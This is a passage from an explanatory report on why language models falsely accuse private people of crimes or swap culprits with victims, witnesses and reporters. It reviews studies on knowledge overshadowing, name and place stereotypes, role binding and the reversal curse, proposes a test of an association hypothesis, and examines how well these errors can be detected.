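| Ordinary people: protesters, rioters and strikers | 42% | 43% | 40% | 32% |
| Ordinary people: victims | 33% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Ordinary people: offenders | 8% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| Well-known people: offenders | 10% | 9% | 7% | 22% |

Victims and offenders together made up about 40% of the coverage of ordinary people in every sample, although the victims included people who had lost their jobs or suffered from red tape. Offenders alone were a much smaller group, and their share was higher among ordinary people than among well-known people in only two of the four samples. Gans also found that ordinary people's nonviolent crimes rarely made the national news. But the clerk appears in a local newspaper, and the proportions could be very different in one that covers burglaries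 and minor frauds.

The Global Media Monitoring Project, or GMMP (2026), found that newspapers, radio and television portrayed 10% of the women and 5% of the men in their 2025 stories as victims. These more recent percentages don't answer the question either, because they combine private people with public figures and don't cover offenders.

Europeans can ask Google to remove pages from the search results for their names, and these requests offer another view of what the web contains about private people. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) examines requests covering 3.2 million web addresses. From 2016 on, 84% of the addresses came from private individuals, and 18.5% were news pages. About 17% of the removals concerned the person's legal history, a category that also includes acquittals. People ask Google to hide pages that embarrass them,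 so these figures probably overstate how much of the text about private people concerns crime.

Differences between countries in the same study suggest a way to test the explanation. News pages made up 33% of the addresses in Italian requests and 26% in British ones, but only 12% in French and 10.5% in German ones. Bertram and colleagues link this to Italian and British newspapers being more likely to name the people in crime stories. If models copy the pattern of crime reports, they should invent crimes more often for unknown people in Italian towns than for those in German ones. Nobody seems to have checked this, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

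A model can invent crimes even if most texts about private people don't concern crime. If a tenth of the texts that introduce an unfamiliar person and name their town were crime reports, a model that reproduced this proportion would put a crime in a tenth of its invented biographies. The true proportion is unknown, and the wording of the question could also change how often the model invents crimes, since a request for a biography may lead it to write something like a CV instead.

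### When common facts crowd out rare ones

A model may also have learned the right fact about someone and still give a more common one. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked the open model OLMo to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers searched the training text and found 431 mentions that paired AI scientists with men and none that paired them with women.

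They call this *knowledge overshadowing*. A question contains two conditions, A and B, but the model answers almost as if B were missing:

P(answer | A, B) ≈ P(answer | A).

The answer combines parts of true statements into a false one. Here, A is "AI scientist" and B is "female".

To measure the effect, the researchers trained existing models further on made-up facts. Each set of facts contained many examples of one pattern and few of another. They then tested how often a model gave the common pattern's answer to a question about the rare one. This table gives the error rates for Llama-2-7B.

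| Common to rare examples | When did it happen? | Where did it happen? | Person's gender | Questions with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 46% | 51% | 58% | 73% |
| 25 to 1 | 50% | 59% | 60% | 77% |
| 50 to 1 | 59% | 68% | 63% | 82% |
| 100 to 1 | 71% | 74% | 68% | 83% |

The rates rise with the imbalance in every column, even though all the rare examples were in the training data. A model can therefore get a fact wrong after being trained on it, if a similar fact is much more common.

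Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned the pattern into a formula. Suppose that the clerk's town is known for a bank robbery. A hundred texts describe a robber from the town and two describe her. The formula for the effect of this imbalance is

R = α · log(P / P₀).

P is the number of examples of the common fact divided by the number of examples of the rare one, in this case 100/2 = 50. α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. R is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives that answer where it is correct. If the model describes the robbers as robbers 80% of the time and the clerk as a robber 20% of the time, R is 0.25. Because of the logarithm, R rises as much when P goes from 10 to 100 as when P goes from 1 to 10.

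Formulas of the same shape describe the effects of model size and of *relative length*, which is the length of the question divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare fact. If the question has ten tokens and the clerk's name takes up two, the relative length is 5. Adding eight more tokens about the town raises it to 9. By this formula, a neighbour who adds detail about the town but not the clerk makes the error more likely. For example, when GPT-4o was asked briefly about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, a famous thought experiment, it correctly put the chance of finding the cat alive at 0%. When a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the usual version of the puzzle.

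The researchers trained models on sequences of random tokens, varying one factor at a time, and fitted the formulas to these models. They then used the fitted formulas to predict the error rates of models trained on made-up facts in ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. The formula can't hold at every imbalance, because a logarithm keeps growing and an error rate can't exceed 100%. In the random-token tests of the 2024 study, Llama-2-7B's error rate had already reached 100% at an imbalance of 100 to 1.

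Larger models did worse in these experiments. On questions about when an event happened, at a ratio of 100 to 1, the error rate was 26% for a model with 410 million weights and 71% for Llama-2-7B. This seems to conflict with the results of Smith and colleagues, whose larger models recalled rare subjects better. Both can be true if a larger model stores more rare facts but also applies common patterns more readily when the two compete. The largest model in the overshadowing experiments had 13 billion weights, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in current commercial models.

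*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) looks for the cause in competing pathways through the network's attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. It finds words in the question that hardly affect the model's prediction and increases their influence. On their own test of overshadowing, this raised Mistral-7B's share of correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5%.

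None of these experiments involved crimes or private people. Overshadowing also isn't specific to crimes. It would lead a model to attribute a crime to the clerk only if the crime were the more common fact, as in the robbery example. In a town known for its university, the model could call her a professor for the same reason. Overshadowing is a good explanation for accusations that resemble a real, better-known case, but nobody has identified such a case behind the answer about Holmen.

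### Stereotypes attached to names and places

A name can suggest a person's sex, age, origin or ethnic group, and a model may have learned to associate some groups with crime. There is good evidence that models make such associations, but little of it comes from studies of names.

GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as men. OpenAI noted for comparison that men accounted for 73% of US arrests in 2017. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave four models images of people in ambiguous situations. All four associated the image of a Black man with crime, while none did so for a white woman. Three also used crime-related words for white men. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared texts in African American English and standard American English. The models' hidden stereotypes about speakers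 of the dialect were less favourable than the worst human stereotypes researchers had recorded, which dated from 1933.

Studies of names have mostly measured things other than invented crimes. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between two names, and they tended to prefer names associated with white people. But race had the smallest effect of the five factors in the study. The order of the names had the largest, making the models between 2.5 and 22 times more likely to choose the first one, and gender, age and popularity came in between. A preference between names also doesn't show that a model would invent a conviction because of someone's name.

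The way models split names into tokens complicates any such comparison. They represent some names, such as "Emily", as one token and split others, such as "Emilee", into pieces ("Emi" and "lee"). *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined 7,469 fairly common first names and found that 47% of those associated with white Americans were a single token in at least one of twelve systems, compared with 18% of those associated with Black Americans. Even among names from the same group with similar frequency and length, whether a model split a name predicted how strongly it linked that name with competence or trustworthiness. The study didn't test for associations with crime. One that did would need to compare names that models split in the same way, or it could mistake an effect of splitting for an effect of race.

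The place mentioned in a question may matter as well as the person's name. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) asked seven models to rate the safety of neighbourhoods in two cities, including Chicago. When the researchers added a neighbourhood's name to its coordinates, the ratings fell more in areas with a larger share of Black residents. The effect remained after they adjusted for how often each name appears in text and for recorded crime, though the crime adjustment is imperfect because recorded crime partly reflects where the police are active. It is unknown whether these associations carry over to people, but if they do, a model with no information about the clerk except her neighbourhood could be more likely to invent a criminal record for her.

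### Many inventions are harmless

Journalists have found that chatbots often invent spouses. Ben Fritz of The Wall Street Journal reported that various models had named his wife as a tennis influencer, a woman from Iowa and a writer he had never met. In *If You Ask AI Who You’re Married To*, Al-Sibai then asked chatbots who she, her friends and her colleagues were married to. Gemini named her husband as Ahmad Durak Sibai, the name of a Syrian painter who seems to have died in the 1980s. ChatGPT answered that one colleague was married to an Austrian composer with the same surname. It repeatedly named the husband of the author Rax King as "Levon Honkers", a joke from her social media profile. Claude mostly declined to answer.

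These mistakes could have the same causes as false accusations. The falsehoods were about marriage because the questions assumed a spouse and the model supplied one. It might supply a lawsuit in the same way if a question assumed one. The painter and the composer appeared because of their surnames, and a stranger's conviction could enter someone's biography for the same reason.

Even a broad invented biography may contain no crime. ChatGPT refused to name a spouse for the journalist Joe Wilkins but then made up a biography in which he was a professor with two children, a memoir and several poetry collections. The false statements that Monperrus found about himself were also harmless, and GPT-4o usually guessed zero for the number of people someone had killed. Models therefore don't seem to attribute crimes to strangers by default.

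These examples can't show how unusual an invented crime is. Al-Sibai chose the people and repeated some questions in different wordings, and the article doesn't give the total number of answers. News reports, by contrast, make invented crimes look more common than they are, because a single invented murder is more newsworthy than a harmless invention such as a poetry collection, which usually goes unreported. The invented spouses made the news only because there were so many of them.

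### The missing rate

The studies of accuracy leave out the share of false answers that accuse someone, and that share could rise even as models improve. Suppose two models each answer 10,000 neutral questions, such as "Who is she?", about people like the clerk. The older model includes something false in 4,000 answers and the newer one in 1,000, but eight of each model's false answers contain an accusation. The share is then 0.2% for the older model and 0.8% for the newer one, though both make the same number of accusations.

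In this invented example, the share is 0.2% for the older model and 0.8% for the newer one. Researchers would have to measure this share separately for neutral questions and for questions that mention wrongdoing. They should also count answers instead of individual claims. An invented crime often comes with an invented trial and sentence, and a score like FActScore would count each of these as a separate error.

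Changing one part of the question at a time could then show where the accusations come from.

| Possible source | What to compare | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "Who is she?" and "Why did they sue her?" | Many more accusations after the second question |
| Crime reporting | Towns in countries where newspapers do and don't name suspects | More accusations where newspapers name them |
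| Overshadowing | Towns or surnames with and without a well-known crime | Accusations that repeat details of that crime |
| Stereotypes | Names associated with different groups but similar in frequency and tokens | More accusations for some groups |

This test would be much easier to run with made-up names, because researchers would not have to check the facts of anyone's life. But a model has learned nothing about a made-up person, so the results might not apply to the clerk, who appears in two articles about a real fraud.

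## Why do models swap culprits with victims, witnesses and reporters?

A model can invent a crime when facts are missing or a question is loaded, but a role inversion starts with a real crime. If a search has placed the clerk's two newspaper articles in the model's input, the model may misread them. If it answers from its weights, it may have learned to associate her name with the fraud without learning what she did.

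ChatGPT's answer about Brian Hood was probably a recall error, because ChatGPT normally answered without a web search at the time. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews had search results when they accused Martin Bernklau and James Keene, so misreading could explain those answers, though perhaps not fully, since a model given documents still uses its weights. Most experiments study reading, because a researcher who supplies the text knows exactly what information the model had.

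### How older models handled swapped roles

Early tests checked whether a model gives a sentence a lower probability when its participants trade places. Kauf and colleagues found in 2023 that models rated a teacher buying a laptop as more likely than a laptop buying a teacher. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) report in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* that this result held only when one participant was animate and the other was not. A model can pass such a test if it has learned that laptops don't buy things. That doesn't help with the clerk and her manager, since either could commit a fraud or report one. Allyson Ettinger's ROLE-88 test of 2020 used only animate participants. BERT, an early Google model, responded to the swapped roles, but less reliably than people do.

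Lee and colleagues tested seven models from the GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa families on phrases such as "which customer the waitress served" and the swapped version, "which waitress the customer served". They measured the *surprisal* of the verb, which is

surprisal = −log₂ P(verb | context).

Halving a verb's probability raises its surprisal by 1. If a model gives "served" a probability of 1/8 when the waitress does the serving and 1/16 when the customer does, the surprisals are 3 and 4. The difference of 1 shows that the swap affected the model's prediction. For comparison, the researchers replaced one of the nouns, so that an author hired readers instead of an illustrator.

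The models reacted less to swapped roles than to a replaced noun, and the smallest version of GPT-2 didn't react to the swaps at all. People's brains also respond weakly to swapped roles just after they read the verb, but roles influence their expectations slightly later. The models reacted most strongly when a change in the verb's ending reversed the role, as when a meal "was devouring" instead of "was devoured". People's early brain responses to that change are as weak as their responses to swapped nouns. Lee and colleagues therefore suspect that the models relied on cues in particular words and not on a general grasp of who did what.

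Denning and colleagues studied the internal activity of BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, none of which had chat training. They started from 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author" and wrote variants of each, including a passive version with the same meaning and a version with the two people swapped. In all four models, the activity for the original sentence was more similar to that for "The author saved the lawyer" than to that for "The author was saved by the lawyer". The 117 people who rated the similarity of such sentences ranked them in the opposite order, because their ratings mostly reflected who did what to whom, while the models' activity mostly reflected grammatical form.

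A model's pattern of activity can contain information that hardly affects its overall similarity to other patterns. To look for such information, the researchers wrote 1,200 sentences about one person giving something to another, in twelve constructions, and trained a classifier to judge from a model's activity whether two sentences had the same giver. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, reached about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to almost 100% depending on the constructions in the test.

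Attention heads did much better, with the classifier reaching 79% on one of BERT's heads. In most constructions, this head connected the verb more strongly to the agent than to the patient, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. Even these older models could therefore identify roles, but this information had little influence on their overall activity. BERT was the only model whose attention heads the researchers tested.

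### What newer models get wrong

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) compared what newer models represent with what they answer. They wrote 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger, with the person who acted sometimes first and sometimes second. After each sentence they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" Gemma-3-27B-IT answered correctly 99% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 88% and Qwen3.6-27B 79%. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one of the three with chat training. Qwen3.6-27B is about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

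A classifier could identify the agent from the models' internal activity with 98% to 99% accuracy. So Qwen3.6-27B's activity seems to have contained information about the roles in nearly every sentence, including many where the model named the wrong person. But the researchers had trained this classifier on other sentences about the same two people. On a new pair, its accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% using activity at the person's name, and to below 50% using activity at the end of the sentence. The models may therefore mark the roles of doctors and nurses differently from those of drivers and passengers. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that agents partly separate from other roles even in the final layer of a model with about three million weights, while the other roles largely overlap.

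Word order still misleads some recent models. *ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested eight models that process both images and text, and one of its tasks uses text alone. Each sentence in that task describes a man in red doing something to a man in blue, or the reverse, and the model must choose who is doing it. The hardest sentences mention the man being acted on before the man acting, as in "Blue is pushed by red." This table shows how often six of the eight models chose correctly on those sentences.

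| Model | English | German | Turkish | Japanese | Korean | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88% | 88% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11% | 16% | 1% | 42% | 42% | 13% |

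Guessing would give most of these models about 50%, so a score of 17% points to a systematic error, most likely taking the first person mentioned as the agent. For MiniCPM-V-4.5, an answer counted only if it stayed the same when the two options were swapped, so inconsistent answers also lowered its scores. Each score is based on only 22 or 24 different sentences. Abtahi and Maksud also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and report generally high scores, with some variation between languages.

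Court reports contain many passive sentences. If an article says "the manager was reported by the clerk", a model that treats the first person named as the agent will conclude that the manager reported the clerk. These results suggest that some small models could easily make that mistake, even in English, and that the larger ones rarely would, except for Qwen2.5-VL-32B in German.

A model's expectations can also override the meaning of a sentence. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences in which one clause sits inside another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed." Half describe ordinary events, and the other half have the same structure but describe absurd ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Without their reasoning modes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified who did something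 in 74.6% of the ordinary cases and 59.5% of the absurd ones.

The gap between ordinary and absurd sentences widened as the sentences became more complex. When sentences had one inner clause, Claude correctly answered 99% of the easiest questions about ordinary sentences and 95% of those about absurd ones. With six inner clauses, it answered 81% and 43% correctly. Turning on its reasoning mode raised these last two figures to 95% and 92%. Reasoning didn't always help. Gemini once concluded that nobody had read the mailman his rights, although in the sentence a teacher had.

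If expectations work the same way in crime stories, a model might assign the conviction to whoever seems the most likely culprit. But a clerk who reports her manager is far less strange than a mailman who seats a waiter, and newspapers don't nest six clauses. A real article may instead be difficult because it names the clerk once, calls her "she" or "a colleague" for ten paragraphs, and mentions the verdict at the end. All these experiments use single sentences, so they can't show how often a model loses track of roles over a whole article.

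### Relations that point the wrong way

A model can also recognise how two people are related but reverse the direction, for example by making a father the son. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) tested five small open models on 5,457 sentences. Each question gave a sentence, named two people or things in it, and offered three answers: the relation in the direction asked about, its inverse, and an unrelated option.

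Many of the scores are extremely low. They are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each relation and then average over relations. With the original names and no definitions of the relations, the models scored between 0.9% and 37.7% in one direction and between 2.0% and 67.3% in the other on FewRel, one of the two sources of sentences.

The answer key may account for part of this. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and the question is what the relation is from Aage to Niels. The key's answer is "child", which makes sense if the answer describes Aage. But one version of the prompt defines "child" as meaning that the subject has the object as a child, which would make Niels the son of Aage. The same prompt defines "father" as the male parent of the subject, so by its definitions the right answer is "father". A model that followed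 these definitions exactly would be marked wrong, and the same conflict affects the question in the opposite direction.

The paper doesn't show how many answers have this problem. The label "child" applies to 988 sentences, or 18% of the collection, and a few other relations might be affected too. But the key probably doesn't explain all of the low scores. When the researchers added definitions to the prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's score on FewRel rose from 2.7% to 69.6% in one direction. If conflicting definitions had been the main problem, adding them should have lowered the score. Scores near 1% are also far below chance, so some models may have consistently reversed the relations or answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

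Efeoglu and Paschke also tested whether models do better with names they may know from training. They replaced the original names with invented ones, so that Niels Bohr became Devin Rodriguez, or with "XXX" and "YYY". On FewRel, without definitions, the average score was 42.5% with the original names, 39.6% with invented ones and 37.7% with the letters. Differences on the other set of sentences were smaller and less certain. The replacement program could also give a mother a man's name, which would make the sentence harder for reasons unrelated to familiarity. At most, these results suggest that a familiar name helps a little. Where the answer key is wrong, a higher score may mean that the model did worse.

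### Why the reversal curse is a different failure

The reversal curse limits what a model can retrieve, but it doesn't explain why models swap roles. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities. Thirty of the facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

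| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

When the model had seen a name only before its description in training, and the researchers gave it the description and asked for the name, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. They found a similar imbalance with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name Cruise as her son.

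Suppose a model learns from a sentence beginning with a clerk's name that the clerk reported a manager. Because of the reversal curse, it may be unable to answer when someone asks who reported the manager. Role inversion is a different error, in which the model states that the manager reported the clerk. Berglund and colleagues found that the reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt, so it can't explain why a model misreads an article that a search has just supplied.

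The reversal curse could still contribute to an inversion from memory. A newspaper might write, "The whistleblower who exposed the fraud was", followed by the clerk's name. When the neighbour later types only the clerk's name, the model has to go from name to description, the direction in which GPT-3 got 0.1% right. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) scored answers more generously, by how many of the right words they contained. For facts stated with the description first, six chat models still scored only 5% to 11% when given the name, compared with 85% to 94% when given the description. The model may recognise the clerk's name but be unable to retrieve the word "whistleblower".

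Models trained on facts with the name first could hardly ever produce the name when given only the description, but they chose the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time. They had evidently learned the connection but couldn't retrieve it without seeing the options. Models trained on facts with the description first could answer the same question correctly without options, but did little better than guessing when the options were shown.

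Lin and colleagues traced this to a habit of starting from names. When told to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually began with one of the names in the options and tried to recall something about that person. In one case, Llama-2-13B-chat had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed a symphony called "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and then chose Pendleton. If someone asked whether a court had convicted the clerk or the manager, the same habit could lead a model to attach the manager's conviction to the clerk. That would be a real role inversion, but the study doesn't report how often models attached a fact to the wrong person this way.

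The reversal curse probably affects rare facts more. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because text mentions a few things very often and most things rarely. Thousands of articles about a famous whistleblower will include both word orders, but the two articles about the clerk may contain only one. The researchers reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text, with names kept intact.

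### Could a failure of binding explain both?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that a deeper cause is a failure of *binding*, the joining of separate pieces of information into one representation of a person or thing. They argue that a model represents a person one way when it reads the name as the subject of a sentence and another way when it predicts the name as the object, so what it learns about the person in one position is hard to use in the other.

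They also argue that learning about one person can alter what the model has learned about someone with a similar name. Let a and b be the model's internal patterns for two people, and let α and β be the activity in the previous layer that produces those patterns. If a training step involves both people, it changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b.

L is the model's prediction error, and η sets the size of the step. The term with ∂L/∂a is the correction meant for the first person. The other term is a correction meant for the second person, and its size depends on the overlap α·β. If ‖α‖² and ‖β‖² are both 1 and the overlap is 0.3, that correction moves the first person's pattern 30% as far as it moves the second person's. With no overlap, it doesn't move the first person's pattern at all.

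To test these ideas, Wang and Sun trained small networks on invented facts. When each person was a single unique symbol, ordinary networks learned to reverse facts well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. When people had two-part names, with each part shared by ten people, the same kind of network got 0% right. A redesigned network that used the same representation in both positions could reverse many of the facts, but did much worse as more people shared each part of a name.

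The overlap between similar names explains identity merging better than role inversion. It could lead a model to confuse the clerk with a namesake, but there is no obvious reason it would lead the model to confuse her with a manager whose name is quite different. Separate representations for the two positions are more relevant to roles. A model might learn from "The judge thanked the clerk" but be unable to use that fact when a question begins with the clerk's name. However, the experiments show models failing to connect facts, not swapping the people's roles, and none of them involved real people.

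### A name linked to a crime without a role

A more direct explanation of role inversion is that the model has learned that a person is connected to a crime but not what the person did. When it writes about the two, it fills in the role that people connected with such a crime most often have. If that role is the culprit, it describes whistleblowers, witnesses and reporters as culprits too. This *association hypothesis* depends on the distinction, found in the title of *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), between learning that two things appear together and learning how they are related.

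The hypothesis can be written as a formula. Let w be the probability that the model recalls someone's true role, and let c be the share of people linked to such crimes who are culprits. If the model always answers and falls back on the usual mixture of roles whenever recall fails, then for anyone who is not a culprit

P(model calls the person the culprit) = (1 − w) × c.

Suppose 70% of the people whom texts connect with frauds are culprits, 15% are victims, 10% are whistleblowers or other witnesses, and 5% are reporters. These shares and the three recall rates in the table are invented.

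| Chance of recalling the true role | Whistleblower described correctly | Whistleblower called the culprit | Culprit described correctly | Culprit called a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.5% | 3.5% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 63% | 73% | 9% |

In every row of the table, whistleblowers become culprits seven times as often as culprits become whistleblowers. If models mixed people up at random, the two errors would be about equally common. Tests that include mainly culprits could miss the problem, because a model's default answer happens to be right for them. Even with a recall rate of 10%, a model describes 73% of culprits correctly.

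The two articles that mention the clerk would make this mistake more likely. They cover an arrest and a conviction, so words like "fraud", "court" and "guilty" may appear many times, but they mention only once that she reported the manager. *Hubble* showed that a model can retain one detail of a biography and lose another. If the model retains her link to the fraud but not the fact that she reported the manager, the hypothesis predicts that it will probably call her the culprit.

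A court reporter could face a greater risk than the clerk, even though far more texts mention the reporter. Suppose that 400 articles about convictions carry his byline and 20 texts describe him as a journalist. In a model that went only by how often words appear with his name, "convicted" would outweigh "journalist" by 20 to 1, and each new conviction he reported would widen the gap. The share of texts that make a person's role clear would then predict the risk of a role inversion better than the number of texts that mention the person.

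Bernklau's case fits this pattern, though Copilot may have taken the same shortcut while reading articles with his byline. Keene's case is more complicated because it involves two men. A model could link Keene, Larry Hall, a prison and a life sentence without storing which man received the sentence.

### Reasons for doubt

The hypothesis assumes that culprit is the most common role, but nobody seems to have checked this in the text that models train on. In three of the four samples of American national news that Herbert Gans analysed, victims took up more of the coverage of ordinary people than offenders did. If training text has the same proportions, a model that has not retained the clerk's role might describe her as a victim of the fraud. The proportions could differ by type of crime. A fraud against a housing office may have no individual victims for a newspaper to name, and court reports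 always name the defendant if the law allows.

The attention heads in BERT and the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B also contained information about roles while the models were reading, so these models didn't treat text as a collection of unordered words. Models process sentences the same way during training, so that information could also shape what their weights retain, but none of the reading experiments measured how much of it the weights keep.

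The model may instead have stored the role correctly but go wrong while generating the answer, because an early phrase can steer the rest. Suppose it begins by writing that the clerk "was involved in a fraud case". This is true, but in many texts the next words would be about a guilty plea or sentencing. The model might continue that way even though it would correctly answer a direct question about whether she reported the fraud or committed it. Knowledge overshadowing is a related explanation, in which the manager's better-documented conviction displaces the fact that the clerk reported the fraud.

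None of these explanations fully covers the known cases. For example, if ChatGPT invented the payments to an arms dealer that it attributed to Hood, these explanations would not account for them.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

Nobody seems to have tested the association hypothesis on real people. The studies of reading use invented sentences, the studies of recall use invented facts without culprits or victims, and the known inversions come from individual complaints.

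A test could start from several hundred court cases with a clear outcome. Before seeing any model's answers, researchers would list the culprit, the person who reported the crime, a victim, a witness and the journalist who covered the trial, wherever the public record names them. They would then search the published training text of a model such as OLMo and count the passages that mention each person and how many of those make the person's role clear. They could then compare whistleblowers and culprits with similar counts, so that fame would not distort the result.

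The researchers would put the same questions to the model under different conditions:

- With no documents, they would ask only who the person is. If the hypothesis is right, whistleblowers should become culprits much more often than the reverse.
- With no documents, they would then ask directly whether the person reported the crime or committed it. A correct answer here after a wrong one to the open question would suggest that the model had retained the role and went wrong while writing.
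- With the original article in the prompt, they would repeat the open question. Errors that disappear would point to recall, and errors that remain would point to reading.

Researchers would have to record refusals separately, because a model that declines to discuss private people would otherwise appear to get their roles right. If a model misidentified 5% of whistleblowers as culprits and 1% of culprits as whistleblowers, about 280 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Rarer errors would require many more people.

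Real cases can't fully separate the effect of association from other differences between whistleblowers and culprits. To isolate that effect, researchers could train two copies of a model on invented crime reports. Most people connected with a fraud would be culprits in the first copy's training text and whistleblowers in the second's. The researchers would also train both copies on the same few articles about other people, with each person's role stated once. If the association hypothesis is right, then when the copies fail to recall those roles, the first should turn whistleblowers into culprits and the second should turn culprits into whistleblowers. If both copies made the same mistakes, the usual mix of roles in the training text could not be the cause.

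## How well can these errors be detected?

A person or program checking a chatbot's answer about the clerk can compare it with the two newspaper articles, if they are available. Otherwise, the checker has to rely on signs from the model itself, such as whether it gives the same answer twice. Researchers have tested both approaches at length on invented names and dates, but hardly at all on role inversions about real people, so any estimate for role inversions has to come from tests on similar errors.

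### Checking an answer against a source

In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil and colleagues gave language models a correct text and a falsified version of it, and told them to name the type of error. The table shows how often five of the models named the right type for English texts.

| Model | Entity errors, question answering | Relation errors, question answering | Sentence errors, question answering | Relation errors, dialogue summaries |
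|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 87% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 85% | 73% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 84% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 78% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% | 66% | 53% | 58% |

Across the four languages, leading models mostly scored between 70% and 85% on relation errors in question answering. These scores measure how well the models identified the type of error, not how well they detected one, because they were told that the text contained an error and were given the correct version. Guessing among the three types would have scored about 33%. GPT-4o also had an advantage because the researchers had used it to insert the errors.

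The high scores on entity errors are weak evidence that role inversions can be detected. Swapping the clerk and the manager would count as an entity error, but the researchers created these errors by replacing a name with another plausible but wrong one, whereas both names in an inversion belong in the story.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, set a task closer to real checking. They had a language model write 3,396 short claims, some accurate and some false, about 85 recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals. Seven models then received the full text of a decision with one claim, and had to label the claim as supported, refuted or not found in the text. The table shows the models' average accuracy for each way of making a claim false.

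| Change to the claim | Correct label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A changed condition, such as "regardless of" for "if" | Refuted | 97% |
| The opposite outcome, such as "reversed" for "affirmed" | Refuted | 96% |
| Another name from the same decision | Refuted | 91% |
| The majority's view credited to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% |
| A plausible detail missing from the decision | Not found | 81% |
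| An argument that the court never discussed | Not found | 80% |
| An earlier case that the decision never cites | Not found | 72% |

The 96% accuracy for opposite outcomes is less relevant to role inversion, because those claims keep all the parties in their roles and change only what the court decided. Claims that swap one name for another from the same decision are a closer match, and accuracy on them ranged from 80% for gpt-oss-120b to 98% for Gemini 3 Flash. The swapped names included statutes and judges as well as defendants, so accuracy for swapped people alone could be higher or lower. Still, a good current model given the clerk's two articles would probably notice that the court had convicted someone else.

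An invented crime may be harder to catch this way. The articles about the housing fraud don't mention a theft from a charity, so they neither confirm nor contradict it. The seven models wrongly marked 15.4% of such unsupported claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 49% of the unsupported claims, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted 4%. Gemini's result may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the researchers had also used Gemini to collect the examples they modelled the claims on.

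The test also leaves out the cases that matter most for defamation. Demir and Canbaz excluded decisions that triggered the language model's safety filters, including some with detailed descriptions of sexual violence or killings. Martin Bernklau and Arve Hjalmar Holmen faced accusations of these kinds, which an automated checker might refuse to process.

Several models checking together would catch more errors than one model alone. There were 290 claims that at least three of the seven models got wrong, but only eight that all seven got wrong.

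Some of the remaining errors occurred because the models relied on background knowledge. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, but many models filled in what the law covers and labelled the claim as supported. A lawyer might well agree with that label, but filling gaps this way is risky when the claim is about someone the model already associates with the wrong role.

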